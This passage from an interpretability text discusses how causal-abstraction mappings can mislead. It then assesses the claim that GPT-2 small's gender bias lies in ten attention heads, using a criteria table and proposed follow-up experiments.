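One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the example, no straight line fits the letters' positions in the alphabet, which run 14, 19, 5, 2 as the activation rises. But a linear mapping still fits a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which the model records only which half of the alphabet the letter is in, because the sign of the activation happens to match. A new prompt about a babysitter would show that both versions are wrong, because they predict "he" where a model with the usual stereotype writes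 "she".

The linear restriction also assumes that models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. If a large model did store a stereotype non-linearly, a linear search could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since lifting the restriction leaves no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. However, they also found that simpler mappings gave a perfect score as models received more training. This suggests a useful control, in which researchers check whether a trained network needs a simpler mapping than an untrained one.

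Linear mappings can still go wrong in the way Makelov and colleagues described, by combining a direction the model ignores with one that affects its output. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the example of a model that matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects. Its activations may also separate sentences by gender, although gender plays no part in the task. A search could then map a gender variable onto a mechanism for grammatical number. Tests on new inputs therefore have to include sentences in which gender and number vary independently.

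### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

One claim to judge by these criteria is "GPT-2's gender bias is located in ten attention heads." It is a natural summary of Vig and colleagues' finding that patching ten heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect on Winobias sentences as patching all 144.

| Criterion | Status | Experiment that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Partly met: the test covers how the model resolves pronouns, which is only one form of gender bias | Repeat the test on other behaviour, such as stories about people in various jobs |
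| Sufficiency | Met in comparison with other heads | Compare the ten heads' effect with the total effect, and patch neurons as well |
| Necessity | Not shown by this result | Change the pronoun but hold the ten heads at their original attention, and measure how much of the effect remains |
| Specificity | Not shown | Patch the same heads in sentences where a word such as "actress" states the gender |
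| Reliability | Partly met: the top heads were similar with and without filtering of the data | Repeat the selection on random halves of the sentences and on reworded ones |
| Convergence | Partly met: three other searches overlapped, but on a different task | Run several methods on the Winobias sentences |
| Uniqueness | Not shown | Exclude some of the ten heads and search for a replacement set |
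| Normal route | Not shown | Check that neurons in later layers stay within their usual range |
| Robustness across models | Not met for the particular heads | Repeat the search in other sizes and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 |
| Predictive validity | Not shown | Ablate the ten heads and measure stereotypes in a task that played no part in selecting them |

The word "located" is the weakest part of the claim, because the experiment compared heads only with other heads. Vig and colleagues also found large effects in neurons, though in a different test. Ten heads can therefore account for all of the effect that passes through attention while much of the bias lies elsewhere in the model.

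The convergence result needs a similar qualification. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* looked for heads that bring bias into the last position of a prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Vig and colleagues patched attention from a pronoun to the words before it. If both methods used the same sentences and each chose ten of the 144 heads, they would share about 0.7 heads on average by chance (10 × 10 / 144). Sharing five or six would then be strong evidence that the choice of method doesn't determine the answer.

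Uniqueness is harder to establish, since there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten heads from 144. Vig and colleagues' procedure found one set that works. A quick first check would be to exclude the set's most important head and search again. If another ten did just as well, the bias would be spread over more heads than the claim suggests.

On robustness, *What Changed?* (2022) repeated the mediation analysis on fine-tuned or debiased versions of GPT-2. The top heads were in different layers depending on the version, so "GPT-2" in the claim should read "the original GPT-2 small".

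The specificity experiment could change the claim most, because the ten heads may connect pronouns with earlier nouns in every sentence. A further test could use sentences in which only grammatical number identifies the right noun, as in "The nurse thanked the farmers because they". If patching the same heads had as large an effect on these sentences, they would be general pronoun heads that also pass on a stereotype formed elsewhere, perhaps in the neurons that process "nurse".

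The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that, in the original GPT-2 small and on the Winobias sentences tested, changing the attention of ten selected heads shifts the odds between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped endings about as much as changing all 144 heads.
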